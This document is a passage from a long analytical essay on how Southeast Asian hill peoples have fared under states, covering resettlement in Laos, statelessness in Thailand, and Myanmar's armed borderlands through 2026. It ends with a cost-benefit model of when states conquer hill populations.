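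Most of these reports come from campaigners or relatives, and the closure keeps out anyone who might check them. But if the reports are roughly right, small groups have stayed outside a modern government's control for half a century, while living with hunger and constant danger. They also have few places left to flee to. UNPO says that Thailand and Vietnam have agreed to send Hmong refugees back.

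### Bringing the village to the clinic

Until the late 1970s, the Lao communists promised to bring development to the mountains. After 1985, they began moving mountain villages down to the roads because this was cheaper than building schools and clinics throughout the hills. They also wanted to end swidden farming and draw the minorities into Lao culture. A 1998 plan would have gathered 450,000 people, about half of them from relocated villages, into 87 "focal sites". Foreign donors were to provide most of the money.

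By then the government had good evidence that relocation was dangerous. In 1996 Goudineau's team had surveyed 67 relocated villages and interviewed about a thousand families. Some villages had lost up to 30 per cent of their people in the first years after moving, mostly to malaria, which had been much rarer at their old altitude. In 1976 officials had forced the Hmong village of Ban Namvang to move from 2,000 metres to a road at 800 metres. Fifty-two people died in three months, and the survivors went back up.

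Those were the worst cases, but a later survey of Long district, in the far northwest, also found higher death rates in resettled villages. Each year 3.99 per cent of their people died, compared with 2.32 per cent in upland villages. In a village of 300, that would mean about twelve deaths a year instead of seven. Another study found that child deaths among Akha who had moved to lower slopes rose from 133 to 326 per thousand live births.

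Many families also had less to eat. Most good valley land already had owners, and new rules limited fallow periods to three years, which wore out the soil on the slopes. In three resettled villages in Vieng Phu Kha district, the time each year when a family had run out of rice rose from 1.8 to 3.3 months.

*Displaced minorities*, an account of the 1996 survey, says that major donors responded by attaching conditions to their aid. The resettlement continued anyway. In 2001, under American pressure and with the promise of $80 million in UN aid, the government set a 2005 deadline for eliminating opium. Students and officials went up to the villages to cut down the poppies. By early 2004 the campaign had displaced an estimated 25,000 people, and UN and American officials privately admitted that growers had no adequate way to replace the income.

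Whether people moved willingly is disputed. In the 1996 survey, villagers described fewer than 12 per cent of the moves as compulsory. Baird and Shoemaker question how voluntary the other moves were. They describe officials who kept returning, pressured village leaders and labelled anyone who objected as being against the government, until the village "volunteered".

But High (2008), in *The Implications of Aspirations*, met settlers who wanted fertile fields, schools, hospitals and roads. They blamed their misery on services that never arrived, not on the move itself. One of High's two case studies was in the southern lowlands, among people looking for new rice land, so it is weaker evidence about highlanders. But Evrard and Goudineau found something similar in the hills. As villages left Vieng Phu Kha's uplands, those who remained lost their trading and marriage partners. So many decided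 to follow that the district head worried mainly about how to keep people from coming down.

These findings are compatible, because a family can want a clinic badly enough to move for it and still end up in a place with more malaria and no clinic. Some villages avoided the choice by officially moving to the roadside while keeping their old fields in the hills, with houses beside them. The villagers went down to the roadside when an official or a foreign expert was due.

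Dam projects now move people as well. The Laotian Times' *Resettlement Progresses in Oudomxay as Dam Project Moves 845 Families* (2026) reports that the Luang Prabang hydroelectric dam affects 4,252 people in one district of Oudomxay, a mountainous province. By early May 2026, two of the eleven affected villages had finished moving.

### The cost of being unknown in Thailand

The Thai government paid little attention to its northern mountains until the 1960s, when communist insurgents began recruiting among the Hmong. The air force bombed Hmong villages, and the army moved many of the survivors to the lowlands and built roads into the rebel areas. The war ended only after China cut back its support for the insurgents and the government offered an amnesty. The offer came after 1980, and most of the remaining fighters accepted it within a few years.

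Thailand made opium illegal in 1959, but for a long time the government did little to stop hill farmers from growing it. From 1969 a project founded by the king, and later foreign donors, helped them switch to fruit, vegetables, coffee and flowers. The government began destroying poppies on a large scale only in the mid-1980s, when many growers had another crop and a road to get it to market. The campaign in Laos gave growers only a few years to make the same change.

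These farmers gained roads and markets but no rights to their land. A 1964 law let the government declare forest reserves on land where people already lived, and many hill villagers became illegal occupants of their own fields. Farmers who had once moved every few years now risked losing an old plot if they let it regrow, because officials could class it as forest.

Many hill people also lacked a nationality. Officials had missed much of the hill population when they registered households in 1956, and others arrived later from Myanmar or Laos. Being unknown to the state, which had once protected families from corvée, now made it hard to travel, study, own land or get medical care. People spent years trying to prove that they should be on the register.

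On 29 October 2024 the Thai cabinet approved a faster citizenship procedure for 483,626 long-term residents and their children. The Pattaya News' *Thai Cabinet Approves Faster Citizenship Process for Nearly 500,000 Long-Term Residents* (2024) reports that the old procedure could have taken 44 years, which implies about 11,000 cases a year. According to International IDEA's *Thailand moves to end statelessness for almost 500,000 people* (2024), most of these people belong to ethnic minorities or hill tribes and had long been eligible for citizenship.

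*Thai Cabinet Grants Citizenship to 483,000 Long-Term Residents*, an announcement by the Thai government's Public Relations Department, overstated what the cabinet had done. Only the children born in Thailand, about 142,000 of them, can apply for nationality immediately. About 335,000 adults qualify for permanent residence and can apply for nationality after another five years (UNHCR 2024). The decision also leaves out more than 100,000 of the almost 600,000 people whom Thailand has registered as stateless.

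On 1 May 2025 the interior minister directed 1,106 governors, district chiefs and police commanders to begin using the new procedure. The figures UNHCR (2025) published that month count people who qualify, not people who have received papers, and earlier promises to hill people have often stalled in district offices.

### Autonomy on paper in China

China's new government removed the last native chieftains in the 1950s and began listing the country's peoples. The 1953 census recorded more than 400 names for ethnic groups. Officials and scholars reduced these to the 55 minorities that China recognises today, often by putting several peoples under one name, as they did with the Miao.

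Many of these groups received "autonomous" regions, prefectures or counties. By law, the head of an autonomous area's government must belong to the ethnic group the area is named after, but the local Communist Party secretary holds more power and may be Han. Minority officials thus help run the area but cannot depart from national policy. The arrangement has brought these groups jobs, schools and some use of their own languages, but not self-government.

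Roads have changed Guizhou more than almost anywhere else in the highlands. The province once had no carts, but by the end of 2015 every county had an expressway. In September 2025 the government opened the Huajiang Grand Canyon Bridge, 625 metres above the Beipan River. The bridge cut a two-hour crossing to about two minutes. The road over it leads to Anlong, formerly Nanlong, where the Zhongjia rebelled in 1797.

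Where building a road seemed too expensive, the Chinese government often moved the villagers. Between 2016 and 2020 it relocated about 9.6 million poor people nationwide, including some 1.9 million in Guizhou, many of them to apartment blocks on the edges of towns. Only some of the people relocated belonged to ethnic minorities.

### Smoke and fingerprints

The railway from the Chinese border to Vientiane, the Lao capital, opened in December 2021. Nearly half of its 414 kilometres runs through tunnels, and trains take a few hours to cross mountains that once took mule caravans weeks. But the railway mostly helps people near its stations, and a village two ridges away may still lack a road that is passable in the rainy season.

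States have also improved their identity systems. Vietnam's current identity cards carry biometric data on a chip, and Thailand gives even registered stateless people a thirteen-digit number. A fingerprint database makes it much harder for one person to register under two names, but like the Burmese kings' registers, it contains only people officials have enrolled.

Swidden farmers have to burn their plots, and satellites now pass over several times a day and detect fires that nobody could see from a road. Provinces in northern Thailand ban outdoor burning for part of the dry season, as they did in 2025, because smoke makes the air in Chiang Mai and other cities dangerous to breathe. Much of that smoke comes from forest fires and maize fields, but the bans also apply to a family clearing a small plot for hill rice. Cloud can still hide a fire, and satellite images don't show whose it is,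 so the government needs people on the ground to enforce the bans.

### Fewer freedoms, more people

Outside Myanmar, where armed groups still hold large parts of the hills, hardly any highland people now govern themselves. Most of these populations have nevertheless grown. Vietnam's census counted about 318,000 Jarai in 1999 and 411,000 in 2009. The Hmong, whose ancestors probably arrived in the tens of thousands, numbered about 1.39 million in Vietnam's 2019 census and 595,000 in the Lao census of 2015. Vietnam, Laos and Thailand together now have more than two million Hmong. Vaccines, malaria control and food brought in after bad harvests probably explain much of this growth.

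Hill people may not have had to lose their land or self-government to get medicine, schools and wider markets. In Laos, the policy that was supposed to bring health care to the hills caused some of the country's worst death rates, and nurses could have gone up to the villages instead, as the government had first intended. But medicine, schools and wider markets came mainly through states, and many hill people wanted them. The geographer Jonathan Rigg, whom High cites, interviewed resettled Lao villagers who had lost much of their income and still did not want to return.

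People's attitudes to the state are also hard to infer from what they do. Lê found that minority respondents in Vietnam's Central Highlands trusted the courts less than Kinh did and were less likely to have health insurance, but voted in local elections about as often. Lê treats the lack of insurance as a possible sign that people avoid the state, but it could equally mean that they live too far from a clinic for insurance to be useful.

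The villagers of Ban Namvang, who had gone back up the mountain after losing fifty-two people, still wanted modern amenities. Over ten years they used their opium money to buy two rice-husking machines and install a water supply. When officials again told them to move down to the road, they refused and offered to build proper access to the village themselves, though only as far as the edge of their own land. The province put them on a list to move before 2000, but they were still there in January 2002.

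## Are Myanmar's armed borderlands still outside the state?

Myanmar's government has never controlled all of the country's hills, and in late 2026 armed groups still ran large parts of them. But few people there live without a government, because the armed groups hold courts, tax trade and conscript soldiers. The strongest of them, the United Wa State Army (UWSA), has forcibly moved tens of thousands of people to a new frontier, much as lowland kings once moved captives.

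### Why Myanmar is the exception

The British governed Burma's hills and lowlands separately. By the late 1930s the lowlands had an elected legislature with real powers, while the governor kept most of the hills under his own control and ruled them through chiefs. In 1947 Shan, Kachin and Chin leaders agreed to join an independent Burma in return for a promise of autonomy in their internal affairs. The main Karen organisation, the Karen National Union (KNU), wanted a separate state and stayed out of the agreement.

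Communists rebelled in March 1948, three months after independence, and the Karen National Union (KNU) followed in January 1949. The Karen war began in the lowlands, where Karen fighters held Insein, on the edge of Rangoon, for nearly four months. Over the next decades the army pushed them into the hills along the Thai border. Some of these fighters came from the Irrawaddy delta, so this is a well-recorded case of lowlanders retreating uphill from a Burmese government. But the retreat happened mostly after 1950, and Scott thought his argument was no longer useful for that period. A Kachin rebellion began in 1961.

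Thailand's insurgents went home after an amnesty, but Myanmar's stayed armed. From 1989 the army agreed to ceasefires that stopped the fighting but did not settle the disputes behind it. The groups kept their weapons, their territory and often a share of the local trade in jade, timber or drugs. The Kachin ceasefire lasted from 1994 to 2011, and the Wa ceasefire of 1989 still holds.

### The four cuts

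From the 1960s the army tried to cut rebels off from food, money, information and recruits, a policy called the "four cuts". Villagers supplied all four and were much easier to find than guerrillas. Typically, an officer ordered every household in an area to move beside an army base by a certain date. After that date, soldiers treated anyone who remained as an enemy and burned the houses, rice stores and fields so that nobody could live there.

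A Burmese king resettled people for their rice and labour, whereas the four cuts were meant mainly to deny these to the rebels. Many families crossed into Thailand, and others hid in the forest, like the Karen in the hiding villages. Those who stayed at home might have to give rice and a son to the rebels, and the army might then punish them for it.

The policy worked best away from the borders. By the mid-1970s the army had driven the rebels out of the delta and the Pegu Yoma, a forested range surrounded by lowlands. Rebels in the Pegu Yoma had hills and cover, but no neighbouring country from which to get weapons or food. Rebels along the Chinese and Thai borders survived because they had similar terrain and could also get supplies from across the border.

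### How the Wa acquired a state

The Wa once fitted Scott's description better than almost any other group. *Mining, history, and the anti-state Wa* (2010) describes them as historically autonomous and "fiercely egalitarian", although they traded widely. Their fortified villages raided one another and took heads. The British had only a few field officers on the edge of the Wa hills and occasionally marched troops to the Chinese border to show where it was. In *Sovereignty as Care* (2022), the anthropologist Hans Steinmüller calls most Wa of the past typical "Zomians".

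The Communist Party of Burma came from outside the Wa hills and set up the first lasting central government there. It governed the area from 1971, with weapons, rice and uniforms from China, and built roads, schools and prisons. In 1989 its Wa soldiers and their allies mutinied, drove the mostly Burmese leadership into China and founded the United Wa State Army (UWSA). They kept the party's system of government and made peace with the Burmese army.

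The United Wa State Army now controls about 20,000 square kilometres. *Stalemate*, a review by the journalist Bertil Lintner in The Irrawaddy, puts the area's population at about 450,000 and the army's strength at 20,000 to 30,000 troops. *The Moral Economy of Militarism* (Steinmüller 2019) puts the population at more than half a million. Even using the higher population estimate and the lower troop estimate, about one person in 25 is a soldier, compared with roughly one in 250 in the United States.

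Conscripts typically enter the army at about 10 to 14 years old, and some serve for decades. If one deserts, officials often take his relatives hostage until he returns. Villagers also have to repair roads and work on army plantations. In the village of Yaong Rai, Steinmüller found people planting pine trees for a leader. The leader had earlier had them plant tea on the same slopes, but much of it had died of neglect. Some villagers had since sown rice there, which the work parties now trampled. The workers arrived late, took long breaks and worked slowly.

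After defeating a rival army at the Thai border in 1996, the UWSA forced about 120,000 people to move several hundred kilometres to the land it had won. This was its largest use of force against civilians, and it displaced the equivalent of roughly a quarter of the population it now governs. Its leaders said that farmers who could no longer grow opium needed new land, but the move also broke up local loyalties and left the settlers dependent on the UWSA for protection.

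The Wa State's census is unreliable and its civil administration is weak, so officials find people through personal acquaintances and seize them or their relatives (Steinmüller 2019, *Conscription by Capture in the Wa State of Myanmar*). Scott treated legibility as something a state needs to tax and conscript. The Wa case suggests that a small state can manage without a good register if its officers know enough people in each village. Some captured children grow up in commanders' houses, where they receive food and protection, and may later make careers in the army.

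Wa villagers have also built more irrigated rice terraces since the 1970s. Elders complain that people now work much harder than they used to, but living standards have risen and fewer people are very poor. Steinmüller heard villagers criticise commanders for cruelty, but he also heard a common defence of the system, that the Burmese would overrun the hills without the UWSA. Fear of the Burmese state has helped Wa leaders build a state of their own, though villagers who share that fear may still resent losing a son to the army.

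### Three territories compared

The Kachin Independence Army (KIA) and the KNU also govern people, but neither controls its territory as securely as the UWSA does. Nobody has counted the people living in Kachin and Karen rebel territory, so the table gives the 2014 census figures for all of Kachin and Karen States, including the towns Myanmar's army held. The troop numbers are rough outside estimates.

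| | Wa area | Kachin areas | Karen areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | One party and its army | The KIA and its political wing | The KNU, alongside rival Karen forces |
| Population | 450,000 to just over 500,000 | About 1.7 million in the whole state | About 1.6 million in the whole state |
| Troops | 20,000–30,000 | Perhaps 10,000 before 2021, probably more now | Perhaps 5,000–7,000 before 2021, probably more now |
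| Arms | Artillery, armoured vehicles, anti-aircraft missiles, armed drones | Mostly lighter weapons, some of its own manufacture | Mostly light weapons |
| Revenue | Tin, rare earths, rubber, tea, trade and, for some leaders, drugs | Jade, rare earths, border trade | Taxes on trade, farming, logging and mining |
| Outside patron | China | None it can rely on, though China buys its minerals | None, though supplies come through Thailand |

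The Wa area is closer to China than to Myanmar in most practical ways. People use Chinese money and mobile networks, few speak Burmese, and the UWSA's weapons come from China. Still, Lintner and the anthropologist Andrew Ong, whose book Lintner was reviewing, deny that the Wa are Chinese puppets. Local sources told Lintner that the UWSA had supplied weapons to groups fighting the Burmese army while keeping its own ceasefire.

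### What China took back

The present war began after the army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government in February 2021. Opponents of the coup formed militias called People's Defence Forces, which allied loosely with some of the older ethnic armies. On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive, Operation 1027, and within months had taken much of northern Shan State. In August 2024 one of them, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), captured Lashio, the area's largest town and the seat of a regional army command.

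China had ties to these groups and tolerated the offensive at first, partly because it closed down scam centres that preyed on Chinese citizens. But the army's losses soon threatened China's trade and investments, and CFR's *Myanmar’s Junta Forces Are Gaining Back Ground, Presaging Long-Term Quagmire* describes how Beijing shifted to fully backing the regime. Under Chinese pressure, the MNDAA gave Lashio back in April 2025. The Ta'ang National Liberation Army took the ruby-mining town of Mogok and neighbouring Momeik in July 2024. China brokered a ceasefire in October 2025, and the group handed both towns back the following month.

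Towns and roads changed hands much more than the countryside did. According to Burma News International's *Junta retakes 11.3 percent of lost northern Shan State territories*, the army had recovered only about a ninth of the land it lost in northern Shan State during the offensive, even counting Lashio, Mogok and Momeik. Even so, the ceasefires reduced the fighting. Northern Shan State ranked fourth for its share of the country's political violence in the second half of 2025, but twelfth in the first seven months of 2026, according to *Myanmar outlook* (2026) by ACLED, which records armed conflict.

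The army held an election in stages that ended on 25 January 2026. Asia Sentinel's *No Letup in Myanmar’s Brutal Civil War* reports that voting took place only in areas under military authority, with parties the army had approved. Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, became president in April and offered a hundred days of peace talks. By the end of July, thirteen ethnic armed groups had joined, but none was fighting the army at the time. He demanded that the People's Defence Forces surrender.

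### Who held what in December 2026

Resistance forces held about 38 per cent of the country and 87 towns at the end of 2025, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026). The army has gained ground since, but how much is unclear. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026) counted 17 towns retaken by mid-May, while ACLED counted about 27 by July. Part of the gap comes from different counting methods, since even for the end of 2025 Myanmar Peace Monitor counted 12 retaken towns and ISP-Myanmar counted 15.

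The UWSA's territory remained intact and mostly peaceful. In northern Shan State, the MNDAA and the Ta'ang army kept much of their land after giving up the towns. Minorities also have to live under these new governments. The Star's *Armed group denies allegations of threatening ethnic rights and cultural heritage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the MNDAA denied a Shan committee's accusation that it was undermining the rights and heritage of other peoples in northern Shan State.

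Further north, the KIA held most of the townships it had taken since March 2024, including the rare-earth mines at Pangwa. It had been fighting for almost two years over Bhamo, a river town and army base. On 19 November 2026 its troops took an outpost that cut the army's supply road from Mandalay to Momeik, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

The KNU was under more pressure. In 2024 it and its allies briefly held Myawaddy, the main trading town on the Thai border. MoeMaKa's *Events of 2025* (2025) reports that the army regained the town and the highway to it in 2025, though the KNU captured several border outposts, and that a Karen militia that had kept its distance from both sides moved back towards the army. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reports, citing state media, that in early November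 2026 the army took 11 jungle bases between Mon State and Bago, including a Karen battalion headquarters. Nobody had challenged that account.

The Arakan Army, the third member of the 2023 alliance, had captured nearly all of Rakhine State, much of it coastal lowland. By 4 December the junta's three-month counteroffensive there had made little headway, according to Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026). Mountains separate Rakhine from the Irrawaddy valley, but most of its people are not hill people. The most violent regions in 2026 were Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay, where much of the fighting was on the central plains.

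Prasse-Freeman argues in *An Anarchist Present in Lowland Southeast Asia?* that many villagers in central Myanmar, whom Scott's account treats as obedient, had long kept the government at a distance without moving away. They did this by choosing village leaders who softened officials' demands. Their part in the revolt is a good reason to doubt that independence from the state ever depended only on altitude.

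### What aircraft and drones changed

Steep ground used to protect the army as well as the rebels. Soldiers in a hilltop outpost could see attackers coming and shoot at them as they climbed, while helicopters brought the soldiers food. In the 2023 offensive, rebels used cheap commercial drones to drop explosives on such outposts, so they could do a great deal of damage before they had to climb. The army then acquired many more drones. Particle.news' *Myanmar Military Rebuilds, Signals New Offensive* cites analysts who credit these drones, along with tens of thousands of conscripts, for part of the army's recovery.

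Only the army has jets. By May 2026 Myanmar Peace Monitor had recorded 3,163 airstrike events in 177 townships, including 639 in the 15 townships that the army later retook. That is about 43 per retaken township and 16 per township elsewhere. An army naturally bombs the places it is about to attack, so the difference doesn't prove that bombing won those townships. Since the change of command in March 2026, two to five jets have also regularly struck a single target together, according to Reuters' *Myanmar military escalates civilian killings, monitor warns, amid diplomatic push* (2026).

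An armed group that governs gives aircraft more targets, because it needs offices, hospitals, bridges and mines, which cannot move every few days. In October 2026 an airstrike damaged a bridge on the road between Bhamo and Myitkyina, probably because the army thought the KIA was using it for supplies. ACLED found that resistance groups were turning from large offensives to defensive guerrilla warfare as their losses grew. Forest and slopes can still hide a small band, but they no longer protect a town. In May 2026 the army recaptured Tonzang, in the Chin hills near India, in ten days, according to Fine Day Radio's *Myanmar military recaptures 2 strategic border towns from ethnic militias*.

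Aircraft can reach a hill district in minutes, but holding it is much harder because a government needs soldiers and officials who can live there. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* reports that the army could not properly control the areas it had retaken in 2025, and that people who returned found few services. DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026) describes clashes continuing around Mogok a year after its handover.

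### Refuge, rival state or buffer?

The Wa area functions as a state in nearly every respect except legal status. It is hardly a refuge from states in general, since its own people have to flee to avoid conscription. Ong (2023) concludes in *Stalemate* that it "engages rather than evades" the states around it. The UWSA has never demanded independence from Myanmar, but it wants recognition as a state within the country. In August 2026, its leaders met Min Aung Hlaing in the capital. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta, Wa Armed Group Hold Talks on Regional Autonomy* reports that the government discussed Wa political aspirations there, though the Wa spokesman would not confirm whether statehood had come up.

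It has lasted partly because it is useful to China, which gets minerals, a quiet border and influence over Myanmar's government. The MNDAA gave back Lashio, a town it had won in battle, because China wanted it to, and the UWSA would also find it hard to resist Chinese pressure if China closed the border. But the UWSA is also strong enough that the Burmese army, which is already fighting on several fronts, would need a very large force to conquer the Wa hills.

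The KIA has been less obedient to China. Press reports in 2025 said that China had threatened to stop buying the KIA's rare earths unless it gave up its attack on Bhamo, yet the KIA was still fighting there in November 2026. China needs those minerals, which probably gives the KIA some room to refuse. The KIA's territory is more like an incomplete rival state than a buffer, and it could lose its income if the army retook the mines.

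The Karen have survived with the least outside help. Thailand tolerated the KNU during the Cold War as a buffer against communists and lost interest once that threat had gone. In 1995 the KNU lost its headquarters at Manerplaw and much of its border territory, but its troops kept fighting from the forest. Rough terrain and supplies from across the border have kept the armed movement alive for more than seventy-five years, but they have not been enough to secure a territory like that of the Wa.

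### Running from every army

The war has made people valuable to armies again. The Burmese army began enforcing a conscription law in 2024 and planned to call up about 5,000 people at a time. By November 2026 it was training its thirtieth batch, which would bring the total to about 150,000 conscripts if every batch was that size. *An army of unwilling soldiers* (Khin Yi Yi Zaw, 2026) describes a high school in Ye-U, in central Myanmar, where soldiers and militiamen guarded 22 men bound for the army while children attended classes. Ten of the men escaped on 25 November.

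Some people escape the draft by moving into rebel territory. In February 2024, after the army announced conscription, scores of young Karen left towns such as Hpa-An for countryside under the KNU, according to Karen News' *Urban Karen Youths Seek Refuge Due to Conscription Law* (2024). This is close to the flight Scott described, except that they moved to an area run by another government.

The KIA conscripts people too. Fighting between the KIA and the army had displaced more than 300 Shan families near the Chinese border. In August 2026 they described KIA patrols that seized young men, women and middle-aged refugees, trained them for two months and sent them to the front. In Burma News International's *Escalating KIA Conscription Drives Compound Hardships for Displaced Families Near China Border*, a resident says that patrols waited for people every other day, making it hard even to look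 for food. The KIA's spokesman denied forced arrests but said that everyone in its long-held areas had to share the duties of the revolution.

Many young people now leave Myanmar. ACLED thinks this limits the army's ability to fight, since it shrinks both the number of recruits and the economy that pays for them. Others have crossed the border from hills that the Burmese army does not control. New Mandala's *What it means to be Wa* describes Wei Yu Hua, whom the communists recruited at 13 and who joined the UWSA after they fell. He later fled to northern Thailand, where he lived in a bamboo hut and farmed a steep hillside.

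## What conditions let the hill peoples stay independent for so long?

Lowland rulers could usually have taken any single hill village if they had wanted it badly enough, but most of the time it was not worth the expense. We can put this as a rule:

*A stronger power leaves a population alone when the cost of reaching and holding it exceeds the combined value of its people, its land and the removal of any threat it poses.*

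Kings could raid hills for slaves even where they could not afford to tax the people. A raid only required getting an army to the hills, but holding the population also required keeping soldiers and officials there afterwards.

The rule can easily be made to fit any outcome. If a king invades, we can say that he valued the district highly, and if he stays at home, that he did not. The rule explains policy only if we can measure the cost or value independently and check whether policy changes with it, as Fang and Kung did with the copper price in Qing China. Rulers also misjudged costs, and the officials who pressed for a conquest seldom paid for it themselves.

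### Two ways to lose a valley

In an invented example, the people of a hill district could pay 100 silver coins a year in taxes and labour, its timber is worth 20, and an end to its raids would save lowland farmers 30. The soldiers and officials needed to hold the district would cost 120 in pay and 130 in transport, mostly of food, so a king who took it would lose 100 coins a year.

| Coins per year | At first | After a road | After a copper find, with no road |
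|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Land | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| Threat removed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total value** | **150** | **150** | **430** |
| Pay | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Transport | 130 | 20 | 130 |
| **Total cost** | **250** | **140** | **250** |
| The king's best choice | Stay out | Take it | Take it |

The road reduces the transport bill to 20 coins, which makes the district just worth taking, although nothing about the villagers has changed. If the road had only halved the bill, the total cost would have been 185 coins and the king would still have stayed out. Transport could therefore improve for generations before one more improvement ended the villagers' independence.

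In the last column there is no road, but prospectors have found copper worth 280 coins a year after miners' wages. Together with the timber, this makes the land worth 300, so the king now takes the district despite the cost of getting there.

Fleeing protects the villagers from the king with the road but not from the king who wants copper. If they leave when the road opens, the district no longer has their labour or their raids, and the king would be paying 140 coins to hold timber worth 20. A district with copper is still worth 300 coins when it is empty.

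### Difficult ground

The difficulty of reaching Iron Chain Gorge protected it from the Ming for nearly two centuries. Much of Guizhou lost this protection in the 1720s, though the terrain had not changed, because the Qing court had become willing to pay for a campaign. After 1945, lorries and aircraft made most of the Massif easier to reach, and registers, settlers and new land laws followed.

We know less about how far terrain protected people from slave raiders, because nobody counted captives district by district in Southeast Asia. There are better figures for Africa, where Nunn and Puga (2012), in *Ruggedness*, studied the four slave trades that took more than 18 million people out of the continent between 1400 and 1900. To measure each country's ruggedness, they compared the elevation of each point on a grid with that of its eight neighbours, less than a kilometre apart, and averaged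 the results. A high, level plateau therefore scores lower than low-lying land full of cliffs and ravines. They wanted the index to identify places where people could hide or watch for raiders, such as the cliffs of the Dogon in Mali.

Across 49 African countries, ruggedness alone accounted for almost 30 per cent of the variation in slave exports. Nunn and Puga considered whether raiders took fewer people from rugged countries simply because fewer people lived there. When they allowed for population density in 1400 and distance from the slave markets, the effect shrank by about a quarter but remained strong. By the adjusted estimate, a country with average slave exports would have lost nearly three-quarters fewer people, relative to its area, if its terrain had been one standard deviation more rugged.

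This is good evidence that difficult terrain made raiding harder, as well as taxation, but it is a limited guide to the Massif. The figures cover whole countries and include only captives who left Africa, so they miss people whom raiders enslaved nearby. They also don't distinguish people who fled to rugged places from those who already lived there.

The same paper shows how protective terrain can become an economic burden. Outside Africa, rugged countries tend to be poorer because slopes make farming, building and transport expensive. Rugged African countries face the same disadvantages, but these are offset by the benefit of having escaped the slave trades. That benefit is largest in West Africa, where the slave trades did the most damage, and absent in North Africa, which they barely affected.

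### Workers or land

For most of the period before 1850, lowland kings wanted hill people alive because they needed workers. This limited how many people their armies would kill on purpose, but it also gave rulers a reason to capture people who would otherwise have been of no interest to them.

Slave traders in Africa had a strong commercial reason to deliver their captives alive, but even this gave people only partial protection from being killed. Africa's total population was only about 50 to 70 million during the slave trades. According to Nunn and Puga, traders took away 18 million people, and many more died.

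A population's labour gave it no protection where the stronger side wanted farmland and brought its own farmers. Scott points to North America, Australia, Argentina and New Zealand, where European settlers reproduced the farming they knew from home. The settlers had little use for foragers, herders and shifting cultivators, except as suppliers of goods they could sell, such as furs, and drove them off land fit for crops. Kinh settlers who came to grow coffee in Vietnam's Central Highlands had a similar effect, though the indigenous population there continued to increase.

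Most hill land was of little use to the lowlands until the twentieth century, with exceptions such as Yunnan's copper districts. This was perhaps the most fragile of the conditions, because it depended on distant prices and inventions that hill people could not control. Scott lists oil, bauxite, uranium, dam sites, and rare metals for the aerospace and electronics industries among the things that made remote land valuable. Hill people could move elsewhere, but the resources they left behind would still be valuable.

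Valuable land can help the people living on it resist conquest. The Kachin Independence Army sells rare earths to China and uses the money to fight, so the minerals make Kachin territory harder to conquer as well as more valuable. This works only for a population that already has an army and can reach a buyer.

### Rivals and customers

The presence of several weak kingdoms helped hill people stay independent. A family could leave one ruler for another, and where two kingdoms claimed the same hills, neither could easily enforce its claim. Scott calls these overlapping claims "mutually canceling weak sovereignties". The Hmong who left China in the nineteenth century could still escape a ruler by crossing a border, but by the time of Pa Chai's revolt France ruled both sides of the nearest one.

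Rivalry could also bring a state into the hills, as the Qing contest with the Zunghar Mongols over Tibet helped bring officials into Guizhou. A buffer between two powers is safe while each would rather leave it alone than fight over it. If one power fears that the other will take the buffer, it has a reason to take it first.

Borders still shelter people who avoid or resist governments. Clunan (2011), in *State, Power, Anarchism, A Discussion of The Art of Not Being Governed*, argues that Scott was too quick to announce the end of places outside state control. Clunan's modern examples range from the Pashtun borderlands of Afghanistan and Pakistan to offshore finance and parts of the internet. Most of these groups don't want to replace the state, because they make their living from the differences between jurisdictions. On this view, an area outside state control need not be remote or threaten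 its neighbours. The Wa area, between China and Myanmar, fits this description well.

Trade protected hill people when conquest would have interrupted it. Many scattered gatherers collected forest products, so a court could buy these goods more easily than seize them. In the example with the road, the king gains only 10 coins a year by taking the district. If he already earned 15 a year from trade that an invasion would end, he would do better to stay out.

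This protection lasted only while the buyer needed those particular sellers. The Qing court did not need Yunnan's native chieftains to run the copper mines, so it replaced many of them with its own officials. Trade also let the buyer punish people without conquering them, as the British found in northeastern India.

### The Naga raids

The British could march into the Naga Hills, on India's border with Burma, but for years they preferred not to stay. By 1851 they had sent ten expeditions there. The last stormed stockades and burned villages, according to Captain P. J. Maitland's *Detailed Report on the Naga Hills Expedition of 1879-80*. Lord Dalhousie, the Governor-General of India, then decided to withdraw.

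The Naga Database's *extracts on Nagas from 'Assam Administration Report'* reproduce Dalhousie's case against annexation. He wanted to defend British territory, encourage trade with the Nagas while they were peaceful, and cut it off if they were not. He thought this would show them British power "at less cost, and with more justice" than annexation would.

The troops left in March 1851. Within the year Nagas carried out 22 raids, killing 55 people, wounding 10 and taking 113 captive. Maitland notes that officials traced only three of these raids to the Angami, the group whose affairs Dalhousie had decided to leave alone. Another 19 raids followed between 1853 and 1865, and in 1866 the government created a Naga Hills district. According to The Naga Database, the government's stated aim even then was to protect the lowlands rather than to rule the interior.

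The British moved in after the raids had become less damaging, at least by the official count, which does not fit a simple version of the rule. Raiders killed, wounded or carried off 232 people in those thirteen years, about 18 a year, compared with 178 in 1851 alone. Local officials said an advance was necessary "for the credit of our Administration". A government's embarrassment can evidently count as part of the threat, and it is very hard to measure in advance.

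The Nagas never threatened British rule in India, so the British had no strong reason to try to exterminate them. By contrast, Scott mentions the Mongols and the Huns as rare cases in which herders overran a state. The hill peoples of the Massif were mostly too divided to do this, which made a common defence difficult but also made them less frightening.

A population that can defend its villages is harder to hold, but one that raids its neighbours gives them more reason to conquer it. The safest course is probably to defend the villages without raiding anyone, though many hill groups lived partly by raiding.

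### When kingdoms fell apart

When a state collapsed, it could lose the hills it had conquered. A new king had to fight for the capital before he could deal with distant hills, and officials posted there might lose their pay, their soldiers or their lives. Similarly, Myanmar's crisis since the 2021 coup has let armed groups take territory that the army had held for decades.

Rulers who expect their state to fall soon also have less reason to invest in conquest. If the campaign to take the district with the road costs 300 coins and the district yields a gain of 10 a year, the conquest takes thirty years to repay its cost. There is no evidence that kings thought this way, but those whose dynasties fell sooner would have lost money on the conquest.

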